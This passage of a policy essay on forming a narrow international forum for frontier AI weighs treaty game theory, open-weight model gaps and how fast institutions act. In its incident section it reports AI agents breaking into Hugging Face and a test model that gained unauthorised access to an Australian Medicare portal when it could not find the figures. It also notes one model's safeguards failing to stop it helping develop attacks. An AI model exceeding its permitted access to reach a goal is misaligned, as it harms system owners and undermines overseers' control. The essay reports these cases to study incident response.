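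The trade-off between wide membership and strong obligations affects central bodies most, because they are supposed to have both. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement settled for national pledges with few legal duties so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval. The United States later left anyway. Cihon, Maas and Kemp expect a central AI body to face the same choice: it must "restrict membership to have teeth, or lose its teeth to have wide participation". Separate treaties are one way to avoid this choice. Military AI could have different treaties for testing, liability and limits on use, so that a powerful state could ratify one even if it rejected the others. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, similarly recommended separate but linked agreements for individual greenhouse gases.

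Splitting the subject also makes forum shopping easier. When developing countries wanted the UN's trade and development conference to address intellectual property, rich countries pushed the issue to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the developing countries' protests. The United States has led most successful moves of this kind, but weaker groups sometimes succeed too. Campaigners against landmines left a slow UN process for a new forum that produced the Ottawa Treaty, and opponents of autonomous weapons have threatened to do the same. Powerful states that set up a narrow AI forum would also be choosing their venue.

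Historical evidence is least conclusive on policy coordination. A single body can prevent conflicting rules, but separate bodies sometimes coordinate on their own. The postwar trade agreement and many regional, bilateral and sectoral deals eventually came together in the WTO. That took decades, during which often nothing was done, and there may not be that much time to manage the risks of AI.

The paper mainly warns that locking in a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". A prominent failure could discredit better proposals that followed, and a body that survived without achieving anything could block them. A scattered system would fail this badly only if all its parts failed together. The paper suggests expiry dates, scheduled renegotiation and modules that members can add later. A small forum needs these protections as much as a large one, because its founders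 would be as reluctant to give up their seats as the Security Council's veto-holders have been.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp also expected AI governance to remain fragmented for the time being, and so far it has. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* describes incompatible rules in the European Union, China, American states and dozens of other countries, and treats 2025 as the year hopes of global coherence faded. The fragmentation it describes concerns everyday uses of AI in places such as banks and laboratories, so a few governments might still agree on the gravest dangers.

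### The arithmetic of unanimity

Okada (2022) points out in *Global Climate Cooperation without Sanctions* that international negotiations often require every participant to agree. Suppose each state has a 95% chance of accepting a draft and decides independently. The chance that all of them accept is 0.95 raised to the power of the number of states.

| States that must accept | Chance that all accept | Chance each state needs for even odds overall |
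|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 79% |
| 20 | 36% | 96.6% |
| 193 | 0.005% | 99.6% |

Universal treaties exist, so something must be missing from the calculation that even a draft nearly everyone likes is almost certain to fail with 193 states.

States do not decide independently. If the 193 states decided as 20 independent blocs, the chance of unanimity would be 36%, the same as for 20 states. If they all responded to the same event in the same way, it would be 95%, the same as for a single state. A treaty can also be written so that each acceptance makes the next more likely. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 2000) explains that the Montreal Protocol did this by threatening to restrict trade with states that stayed out. Once enough others had joined, each remaining state preferred to join as well.

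Many bodies decide by majority. If each of 193 states independently has a 95% chance of agreeing, a two-thirds majority is practically certain. But a state that dislikes the result can usually refuse to ratify a new treaty, so majority voting works best inside a body whose members have already agreed to be bound by its decisions.

The calculation also treats all states as equally willing, which makes agreement in small groups look too likely. Suppose the United States and China each have only a 30% chance of accepting, while every other state still has a 95% chance. A forum of those two and one other state then has about a 9% chance of agreement, and a forum of 20 that includes both has about 4%. Cutting the membership from 20 to three still helps, but each state removed would probably have accepted anyway. Any forum that needs both the United States and China must still overcome their reluctance,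 whatever its size.

### How large a group can hold together?

States that sign a treaty may later leave it. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked which agreements could last without an outside authority to enforce them. He found that when many countries share a resource, such agreements could do little to improve on having no agreement. The argument is easiest to follow in a linear version, which Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, credit to Barrett's later work.

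In a simple example, ten identical states can each restrain themselves, perhaps by delaying a risky project. A state that does so loses 10 but gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 3. A state acting alone would have a net loss of 7, so none does. If all ten restrained themselves, each would receive 30 in benefits and lose 10, for a net gain of 20 each and 200 in total.

States first decide whether to join a group. The group then does whatever is best for its members combined, and outsiders do whatever is best for themselves.

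| States in the group | Does the group restrain itself? | Gain per member | Gain per outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No, because each would lose 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | Yes | 5 | 15 |
| 10 | Yes | 20 | – |

A group of five does not last, because a member that leaves gets 12 instead of 5 while the other four still find restraint worthwhile. Four members will stay together, because if one leaves, restraint is no longer worthwhile for the other three, so they stop and the leaver gets nothing instead of 2. No outsider wants to join the four either, since it would get 5 instead of 12. Economists call these conditions internal stability (no member gains by leaving) and external stability (no outsider gains by joining). *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, which applies the same theory to infectious disease, describes the process as a carrot and a stick, in which the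 group does more when a country joins and punishes both the country and itself by doing less when one leaves.

The four members gain 8 between them and the six outsiders gain 72. The total of 80 is 40% of what full cooperation would bring.

The size of the stable group is the cost divided by the benefit, rounded up to a whole number. Here 10 divided by 3 is 3.33, which gives a group of four. Uncomfortably, if the cost stays at 10, the stable group tends to shrink as the benefit rises.

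| Benefit of one act to each state | Stable group | Total gain achieved | Total gain possible | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 7 | 35 | 50 | 70% |
| 3 | 4 | 80 | 200 | 40% |
| 6 | 2 | 100 | 500 | 20% |

All ten states cooperate only when there is hardly anything to gain. Lowering the cost of restraint can even reduce the total gain. If the cost falls from 10 to 5 while the benefit stays at 3, the stable group shrinks to two states and the total gain drops from 80 to 50. Barrett found more generally that cooperation is often hardest when it would achieve the most, because the penalties needed to deter free riding are then too severe to be credible.

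This model is weak support for minilateralism, though people sometimes use it to argue for it. It shows that a small group can survive, but not that the group solves the problem, and it gives every state a reason to hope that others will found the group. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) summarises the later research, which finds that typically only two or three countries join without extra incentives. When countries differ, large groups can form, but only by including countries that contribute little. An extreme case would be an AI treaty with 150 signatories and no frontier developer among them.

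Karp and Simon show that the pessimistic prediction that few states will join depends on how the cost of restraint rises. Earlier models assumed that each further step becomes more expensive at a steady or quickening rate. Without that assumption, a stable group can be any size, even when there is a lot to gain. They also report that laboratory experiments give the prediction only moderate support.

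Okada objects that the model lets states decide only once, whereas real governments can negotiate again and pay reluctant countries to join. In his version, all countries join immediately if governments are patient, and gradually under certain conditions if they are not. But it assumes that no country can leave after joining, and real treaties generally let a state withdraw after giving notice. This is a serious weakness for AI, because a member that unexpectedly took the lead would have its strongest reason to leave when the others most needed it to stay.

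### Why a good record of compliance proves little

States usually keep their treaties. In the early 1990s several scholars concluded from this that punishment hardly mattered. They thought most breaches came from vague wording, a lack of resources or events outside a government's control, so advice, money and openness would do more good than penalties.

*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) uses a story about school orchestras to question whether high compliance with treaties is evidence of cooperation. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75% has hurt the orchestras' playing. She attends 15 concerts in her own district and 15 in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds equally few in both. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but her district's orchestras may have switched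 to easier pieces.

Governments rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break, so a high rate of compliance may mean only that the treaty required little. To find out, one has to measure the treaty's depth, which Downs and colleagues define as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

An invented example of two countries that both have tariffs of 100% illustrates the limit on how deep an agreement can go. The deeper the tariff cut they agree on, the more each can gain by cheating, and that gain grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A threat to abandon cooperation for two periods is enough to protect a 5% cut, but even a threat to abandon it forever cannot protect a cut of more than about 37%. The numbers are specific to this example, but deeper agreements generally need heavier penalties.

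An AI agreement could easily achieve high compliance by requiring little. If governments promise that their companies will run safety tests they already run, compliance will be close to perfect and nobody will be safer. A promise to delay a finished model by six months while a rival was catching up would be a real test of compliance.

Barrett argues that a "broad but shallow" treaty is better when the total cost of solving a problem falls as more countries take part. Climate change fits this description because, when more countries cut emissions, each can make only its cheapest cuts. Frontier AI mostly does not, because a country with no large data centres cannot reduce how much American or Chinese companies must hold back. Adding that country leaves the total cost about the same. For limits on frontier development, this favours a deep agreement among a few states.

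### When one outsider is enough

Each of Barrett's ten states contributes to a shared total, so restraint by four of them does four-tenths as much good as restraint by all ten. Some AI dangers are instead weakest-link problems, in which one capable actor's failure can undo everyone else's restraint. If nine developers withhold instructions for making a new pathogen and the tenth publishes them, the nine will have achieved almost nothing. Smallpox posed a similar problem, because countries could not safely stop vaccinating until the virus had gone from every one of them. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in 1977.

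The model can be changed to fit. Each of the ten states still loses 10 by restraining itself, but now each receives a benefit of 30 only if all ten do so. Four members acting alone would each lose 10. If the other nine restrain themselves, the tenth gains 20 by joining them and nothing by staying out. No state then gains by free riding, so full membership can hold without a penalty. This is more hopeful than the original model, provided that a holdout gains no lead over the others, as it might in a race.

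The remaining difficulty is trust, and states need less of it when fewer of them are capable. A state that restrains itself loses 10 and gains nothing if another secretly breaks the agreement. With these numbers, joining is worthwhile only if the chance that all the others keep their word is above one-third. If there is one other capable state, it needs to be at least 33% reliable. With two others, each needs to be about 58% reliable, with nine about 89%, and with 19 about 94%.

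The forum must therefore include every state with power over an actor that could cause the catastrophe by itself. A state without such an actor adds little to this safeguard and slows agreement, so it should not get a vote on it just to enlarge the membership. The one clear exception is a state that could not cause the harm itself but controls something others would need to cause it, as Taiwan does through its chip factories.

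The rule is stricter than Naím's because it doesn't count shares. The United States and China together have about 82% of the world's AI compute, which is more than the 20 largest polluters' share of emissions in 2009. But the other 18% matters if one developer could gather enough of it to build a dangerous system. If nobody could, two members might be enough for now.

Few dangers are pure weakest-link problems, and a partial forum can still help when each developer outside it has only a small chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose ten developers each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophic accident. If a forum could remove the risk from eight of them, the chance of at least one accident would fall from about 40% to about 10%. But if each unrestrained developer has a 90% chance of releasing a model that someone will use to cause mass death, restraining eight lowers the chance of disaster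 only from nearly 100% to 99%. A partial forum may therefore be worth having against training accidents but nearly worthless against the release of a model that makes mass killing easy. Advocates should specify which danger the forum is for before proposing its members.

### Open models and the membership list

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. The developer cannot recall the copies. The sooner these open-weight models match the best closed ones, the sooner there will be too many capable actors for any forum to oversee.

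By most measures in 2026, the best open models are several months behind the frontier. Epoch AI found that they trailed by an average of four months from January to May on its general index of ability. Its October 2025 estimate was about three months. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on hacking and other cyber tasks and put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten in its earlier tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports six to seven months in October 2026 for the newer GLM-5.3. These figures come from different tests and show no steady trend, so it is too early to say that the gap is closing.

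The gap may also be wider than public tests show. *How far behind are open models* compared these with private tests, which developers cannot prepare for, and suggested that the gap is almost twice as large as the public results indicate. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. Another Chinese model, Kimi K3, did better than GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test but was still far behind the leaders, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks.

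Doubling the four-month estimate gives eight months. That is still much shorter than the three years that governments spent negotiating Kyoto.

A forum of governments with frontier developers would have only a short time to act between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and its general release, unless the forum also covered the companies that publish model weights. Restraint at the frontier might lengthen this period, because developers behind the frontier can train their models on the outputs of stronger ones and would have less to copy. But those with enough compute could keep advancing on their own.

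The membership rule must therefore cover everyone who could build and publish a dangerous model, as well as those who lead the field. A forum of only the United States and its allies would not meet this requirement, since Chinese companies make both GLM and Kimi. A forum that included Washington and Beijing would have power over the leading closed models and these open ones, but it would have to use that power on both. In August 2026, the White House's voluntary review of frontier models reportedly did not cover open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

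Once a model's weights are public, a forum cannot include everyone able to use it. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year or less. At that point the capable actors include private individuals in every country. A forum can include all the capable actors only before release, so its members would need to agree on a capability threshold above which nobody publishes weights.

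Supporters of open models reply that such a limit would also deprive people under attack of a tool for defending themselves. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. But Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Browser makers can still stay ahead of such attacks if they deliver fixes faster. Protecting a population against a new disease is much harder, so the case for restricting release is stronger for models with dangerous biological skills than for those that find software flaws.

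The list of members would also go out of date quickly. Parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty review it every five years, which suits a technology that few countries have acquired since 1970. If an AI forum reviewed its membership that rarely, a company in a non-member country could reach the threshold and publish its model years before the next review.

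## How fast can international bodies act, and how fast would they need to?

Advocates of a narrow forum want it to act within days or weeks. A few international bodies have acted that fast, but governments often took years to create them. Having few members does not help equally with setting up a body and getting it to respond to a danger.

A response has five stages. Someone has to notice the danger (detection) and tell those who can act on it (notification). Those people then have to meet (convening), agree on what to do (decision), and get companies or governments to do it (implementation). A small membership mainly shortens convening and decision, so a small forum will be nearly as slow as a large one if the other three stages take up most of the response time.

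### The record since 1953

In the first five cases below, states were creating something new. In the last two, an existing body was responding to an event.

| Case | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time | New ratification needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | President Eisenhower proposes it, 8 December 1953 | Its statute enters into force, 29 July 1957 | 3 years 8 months | Yes |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | UN General Assembly calls for a treaty, 4 December 1961 | The treaty enters into force, 5 March 1970 | 8 years 3 months | Yes |
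| Moscow–Washington hotline | Cuban missile crisis ends, 28 October 1962 | The line opens, 30 August 1963 | 10 months | No |
| Proliferation Security Initiative | President Bush announces it, 31 May 2003 | Eleven states agree on its principles, 4 September 2003 | 3 months | No |
| Financial Stability Board | Lehman Brothers fails, 15 September 2008 | G20 leaders establish it, 2 April 2009 | 6½ months | No |
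| Security Council Resolution 1373 | Attacks on the United States, 11 September 2001 | The Council adopts it, 28 September 2001 | 17 days | No |
| Covid-19 emergency | First report reaches the World Health Organization (WHO), 31 December 2019 | The WHO declares an emergency, 30 January 2020 | 30 days | No |

Some of these times depend on which event they are counted from. The Proliferation Security Initiative, under which states stop and search ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction, grew out of an incident in December 2002, when Spanish forces boarded a ship taking North Korean missiles to Yemen and the United States let it go for lack of legal grounds to seize the cargo. The initiative took nine months if counted from that incident. The table also leaves out failures such as the Baruch Plan, so it makes international action look quicker than it usually is.

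The two slowest cases both needed ratification. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect 20 months later, once the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states had ratified it. But the United States and the Soviet Union had already taken about 69 of the 99 months to agree on matching drafts, which they presented in August 1967 with the article on inspections still blank. Limiting a decision to a few governments therefore saves little time when they disagree.

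The hotline also needed the agreement of only two governments, but the Cuban crisis had just badly frightened both. During the crisis, Washington needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments signed a short memorandum in June 1963 and had the equipment working ten weeks later. A shared shock also sped up the creation of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the regulation of banks and markets. G20 leaders saved time by enlarging an existing body, the Financial Stability Forum, which already had a secretariat.

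The three bodies that states founded within a year had no power to compel anyone. The Financial Stability Board's charter creates no legal rights or obligations, and members of the Proliferation Security Initiative promise only to use powers they already have. The Security Council could bind every state through Resolution 1373 in 17 days because states had ratified the UN Charter long before. A forum that can give orders quickly will therefore probably be slow to found, unless an older body lends it authority. The Security Council did this without a new treaty when it created a committee to monitor how states carried out the resolution. It could create an AI body in the same way if none of its five permanent members vetoed it.

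### Resolution 1373 and the veto

On 12 September 2001, the Security Council condemned the previous day's attacks. Sixteen days later it ordered all UN members to make the financing of terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them safe haven. The General Assembly had adopted a treaty against terrorist financing in 1999, but only four states had joined it by the time of the attacks. The Council's order made some of the treaty's main provisions binding on all 189 members at once.

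A universal organisation can act quickly if a small group of its members decides for it. UN Security Council resolutions need nine votes out of 15 and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. In September 2001 all five wanted roughly the same thing. Detection and notification took no time because people around the world had watched the attacks. Implementation was much slower. The Council gave states 90 days just to report on what they had done, and many needed years to pass the laws and train the officials.

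Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and the UN Security Council voted the next day on a draft resolution deploring the invasion. Eleven members voted in favour and three abstained, but Russia vetoed it. The General Assembly, where no country has a veto, passed a similar resolution by 141 votes to five on 2 March, six days after the invasion. Neither body could order Russia to withdraw, because Russia could veto any Council order and the Assembly could not make its resolution binding.

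For AI, the veto would matter most where the danger is greatest, because the United States could block an order to pause an American company's model and China could do the same for a Chinese one. The Council might still act quickly against a terrorist group that had stolen a model, since no permanent member would likely defend the group. A narrow forum that gave its leading members a veto would have the same strengths and weaknesses.

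### The Covid-19 alert

The WHO needed no new authority to act in 2020, because its rules on disease outbreaks had been in force since 2007. On 31 December 2019, its staff picked up a public notice about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. On 1 January they asked China to confirm it, and they received information on 3 January, although the rules call for a first reply within 24 hours. The WHO's emergency committee first met on 22 January and was divided. The director-general declared an emergency on 30 January, after the committee met again.

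Convening therefore took 22 of the 30 days, and the decision took the other eight. In *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021), the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which the WHO set up at its members' request, thought that the WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January. It also found that the rules themselves were too slow for a fast-moving respiratory disease and constrained quick action more than they helped it.

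The panel's most serious criticism was that many governments waited after the declaration to see how the disease would develop. It called February 2020 a lost month. The WHO had no power to make governments act, and 41 days passed between the declaration and 11 March, when it began calling the outbreak a pandemic. Even the fastest possible committee would have saved at most 30 days, which is less time than governments wasted after the declaration.

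### Setting these times against AI

Researchers often measure AI progress by the length of the tasks that the best models can complete at a set success rate, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. Britain's AISI, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), put the doubling time at 4.2 months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put it at roughly four. If task length doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year, so models that could handle two-hour tasks when talks began would handle 16-hour tasks a year later.

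| Delay | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 17 days (Resolution 1373) | 0.14 | 1.1 times |
| 30 days (Covid-19 emergency) | 0.25 | 1.2 times |
| 3 months (Proliferation Security Initiative) | 0.8 | 1.7 times |
| 6½ months (Financial Stability Board) | 1.6 | 3 times |
| 10 months (hotline) | 2.5 | 6 times |
| 3 years 8 months (IAEA) | 11 | About 2,000 times |

The last row is not a reliable forecast. METR, the research group behind the measure, warned in May 2026 that its current tests are unreliable above 16 hours, and a trend this steep may not last. At the slower pace of 2019 to 2025, when task length doubled about every seven months, it would grow a little over threefold during a year's delay, instead of eightfold. Longer tasks also don't necessarily mean greater danger. Even so, negotiators who took as long as the IAEA's founders would be writing rules for systems that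 nobody could foresee when they started. The UN took eleven months to go from promising a scientific panel on AI to agreeing on its terms.

Once a body exists, a delay of a few weeks barely matters against this trend, but it can matter a great deal in an emergency. If two companies are racing through training runs that last months, a forum that decides within three weeks can still stop them. If a company is about to publish a model's weights, the forum has to decide before publication. If an attack is already under way, it has hours or days. If a harmful program doubled the number of computers it controlled every three days, that number would grow about fifty-fold in the 17 days that the Security Council took to adopt Resolution 1373.

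### The Australian portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on research questions, without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. When the model struggled to find the figures, it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved internal files. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the company has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". It was still the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

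OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach 83 days after it happened. The breach occurred on 18 June in American time, which was the morning of 19 June in Australia, and OpenAI emailed the government on 10 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives the usual count of 84 days, which combines the American date of the breach with the Australian date of the email. The delay can be divided into stages using government documents that the minister later released to parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* set out in order.

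| Stage | Dates in Australia | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI detects the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI notifies the government | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Officials read the email and confirm the problem | 10 to 15 September | 5 |
| Officials decide to take the portal offline and do so | 15 September | Under 1 |

OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August and may have found it a little earlier, so the first figure is a maximum and the second a minimum. Either way, detection and notification together took 83 of the 88 days before the portal went offline. Once officials had confirmed the problem, they decided and acted within hours.

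A forum could have shortened the 54 days only by setting rules beforehand. OpenAI found the breach because the Hugging Face incident in July led it to review earlier training and testing, and without that incident it might never have looked. It says its current monitoring would have caught the activity and alerted staff for urgent review. If a forum had required such monitoring by June, and OpenAI had complied, that might have eliminated most of the 54 days. A national regulator could have required the same thing.

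The 29 days between discovery and notification are the easiest to save. OpenAI said it spent them "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A duty to notify within 24 hours of discovery would have saved 28 of those days, and a 72-hour limit would have saved 26. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

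A list of officials on duty in each country would have saved some of the next five days. OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 a.m. at an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. A weekend then passed before staff began to check the claim.

A notification rule and a contact list could have saved about 30 of the 88 days, and compulsory monitoring perhaps most of the rest. Faster voting would have saved none, because no international decision was needed. The case therefore supports a standing system for reporting incidents, but provides little evidence about whether seven governments would decide faster than 193.

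Even these time savings depend on what counts as an incident. Experts interviewed by VOA disagreed about what should trigger a warning through the channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to create in September 2026. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested unauthorised access by an AI agent to websites in either country. A similar rule in a forum that included Australia would have covered the Medicare portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital. Under that threshold, OpenAI would have had nothing to report, so the forum would have saved no time.

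*AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion article in The Tribune, argues that the 1963 US-Soviet hotline worked because both sides understood what a nuclear incident looked like, while there is no shared definition of an AI incident. Triolo adds that each government first needs a domestic system that requires its companies to report.

Governments can cause delay too. Australia's prime minister's office and its AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email arrived. A member of the minister's staff suggested informing the institute because "we will get asked when they were advised". The official in charge of the agency's cybersecurity planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. A forum that relied on governments to pass on warnings would have to allow for such hesitation, which would probably be worse if a government's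 own companies were at fault.

Australia has moved fairly quickly since then, but it still has no reporting deadline in force. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review. Mint's *How Australia Plans To Regulate AI Amid Global Safety Concerns* says these include mandatory incident reporting, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) says they ask officials to consider time limits and set no rule or start date. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

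### Hugging Face noticed first

The July breach was more serious, and the victim discovered it much sooner. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was. It had also told the police. OpenAI publicly identified its own models as the attackers five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

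The developer did not notice the intrusion while it was happening in either case. Hugging Face had the staff and tools to catch the intrusion within days, while Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare portal, learned of its breach only from OpenAI's email. A reporting system that relies on victims to report intrusions will therefore work best for technology companies and worst for hospitals, small agencies and poorer countries. Relying on developers to report them instead will work only as well as the developers' monitoring.

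No forum could have convened in time to stop the attack on Hugging Face, but one could have helped find the source. If Hugging Face had been able to send one urgent question to every frontier developer on 16 July, each could have searched its records for the agents, and OpenAI might have identified them days earlier. That would have been valuable if the agents had still been spreading, because often only the developer can switch them off. The full explanation could have waited. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates OpenAI's detailed account and an outside analysis to 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack.

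### Does speed bring error?

Acting within hours sometimes means acting on the wrong facts. On 11 March 2004, the day bombs killed almost 200 people on trains in Madrid, the Security Council unanimously passed a resolution blaming ETA, a Basque separatist group, as the Spanish government had urged. Islamist militants had carried out the attack. The resolution did little practical harm because it ordered nothing against ETA in particular, but a similar mistake about which country had released a dangerous AI system could start a conflict.

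Errors in binding orders can also take years to correct. In October 2001 a Security Council committee put the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi on its list of people whose assets every state must freeze. European courts later found that he had been denied a fair chance to answer the accusations, but the Council did not take him off the list until October 2012. A different fault in Resolution 1373 was its failure to define terrorism. The omission made agreement easier, but some governments then used the resolution to justify broad laws against their opponents.

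False alarms can also slow the next response. In April 2009, the WHO declared an emergency over a new strain of flu within days of learning about it. The disease turned out milder than many had feared, and critics accused the WHO of overreacting. In 2014, the WHO declared an emergency over Ebola more than four months after the first official report from Guinea, by which time nearly 1,000 people had died. Nobody can show that the earlier criticism caused the later delay, but an organisation criticised for one alarm has an obvious reason to be careful with the next. In Australia, officials checked the inbox that received OpenAI's email only once a day, and that inbox often received hoaxes.

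An AI forum could face far more false alarms than the WHO does. OpenAI's review of past activity covered billions of training and testing runs. If an automatic monitor wrongly flagged one run in a million, it would produce 1,000 false alarms for every billion runs. If ten runs in that billion were dangerous and the monitor caught them all, about 99% of its warnings would still be wrong. Companies would have to filter the warnings before telling anyone, but OpenAI says this filtering took 29 days.

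A deadline for a first notice limits that delay without requiring certainty, as long as the sender can correct the notice later. For example, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that a limited set of its internal data had been accessed, and it published a fuller account on 27 July. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, it later corrected how long the attack had lasted and, on 30 July, which outside groups had been involved. If Hugging Face had waited for the corrected version, other companies would have lost two weeks in which they could check their own systems.

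The objection is much stronger against a quick order to stop work. Suppose a two-week pause costs $1 billion and the catastrophe it might prevent would cost $1 trillion. The pause is worth ordering if there is more than one chance in 1,000 that the alarm is real and the pause would prevent the harm. On these invented figures, a forum could order hundreds of needless pauses for each catastrophe it prevented and still do more good than harm, but its members would almost certainly stop obeying much sooner, perhaps after the third or fourth needless pause.

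## What would a narrow forum do, and how would it work?

A forum can respond well to an alarm only if its members have already agreed who must report, who can call a meeting and what the meeting can decide. Calls for such a body often skip these details. At a summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the world may need something like the IAEA" for AI, with the ability to "rapidly respond to changing circumstances", according to an AFP report in Japan Today, *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026). Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) quotes him in slightly different words, but neither account reports him saying who would belong to this body or what it could order.

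The IAEA is an odd model for a fast-acting forum. It opened in 1957, adopted its first inspection rules in 1961 and gained much stronger inspection powers only in 1997, as Maas and Villalobos note in their review for the Institute for Law & AI. Other proposals cover most of what the IAEA model lacks for a fast forum, but none covers all of it.

### What the forum would cover

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides the international work on AI among four possible institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to agree on the facts. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help states to apply them and perhaps check compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would give more countries access to advanced systems, and an AI Safety Project would give safety researchers the computing power and models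 they need. Either new or existing bodies could take on these roles.

A narrow forum would draw mainly on the Governance Organization, and there are good reasons not to draw on the other three. Ho and colleagues want a clear buffer between the Commission's experts and politicians, and a body that votes on emergencies cannot provide one. They also warn that the Collaborative might spread dangerous technology and that a Safety Project might pull researchers away from the companies that build frontier systems.

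In *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, the legal scholar Judit Bayer (2025) would narrow the mandate further. She places governments on two scales, one from liberal to illiberal and the other from favouring corporations to favouring social well-being. She expects any agreement that takes a position on either scale to lose some governments' support. She would therefore start at "level zero", with an agreement to prevent catastrophe that does not mention human rights or other contested values. She compares the threat to an alien invasion, against which even hostile governments might unite.

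Some evidence supports this. The Institute for Law & AI review cites research showing that American and Chinese engineers readily work together on technical standards, while governments are much less willing to agree on ethical ones. But engineers all gain from sharing a file format, whereas a company that halts a model takes a loss. Leaving out contested values removes one obstacle to agreement, but companies would still have this reason to resist. Bayer concedes that a company may prefer a likely profit to protection from an unlikely extinction.

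*The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, a paper from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, proposes a broader forum. It would deal with criminal and terrorist misuse, with harms such as discrimination, and with AI that infringes another state's sovereignty, for example through influence campaigns. SCSP would combine these because states sometimes use private groups as proxies, which makes it hard to separate private misuse from state action. That is a fair point about misuse, but if the forum had to define legitimate political speech first, it might never get to discuss pathogens.

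### Which systems count

The forum could decide which systems it covers by the compute used to train them, by what they can do in tests, or by what they have already done. Compute is the easiest to measure, but any fixed threshold soon goes out of date. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. To keep covering models of the same ability, the threshold would have to fall by about 25% every three months.

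Tests of ability measure the danger more directly. A capability threshold might be a model's ability to copy itself to an outside server without help, or to guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. Altman wants similar but evolving limits on how much smarter than humans AI can become, with further advances depending on stronger safety measures, according to WebIndia123's *I love people more* (2026). There is no agreed scale for "smarter than humans", so a forum would have to translate this into a list of specific abilities. Testers can also miss an ability that a model has.

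The three measures work best together. Compute can determine which models a developer must test, and the results can determine which models need safeguards or a delay. An event such as a model's escape should trigger an alarm regardless of earlier test results. Experts would need authority to revise the list without waiting for every government. Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* lets states veto the basic standards but not their technical enforcement.

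### Who belongs and who votes

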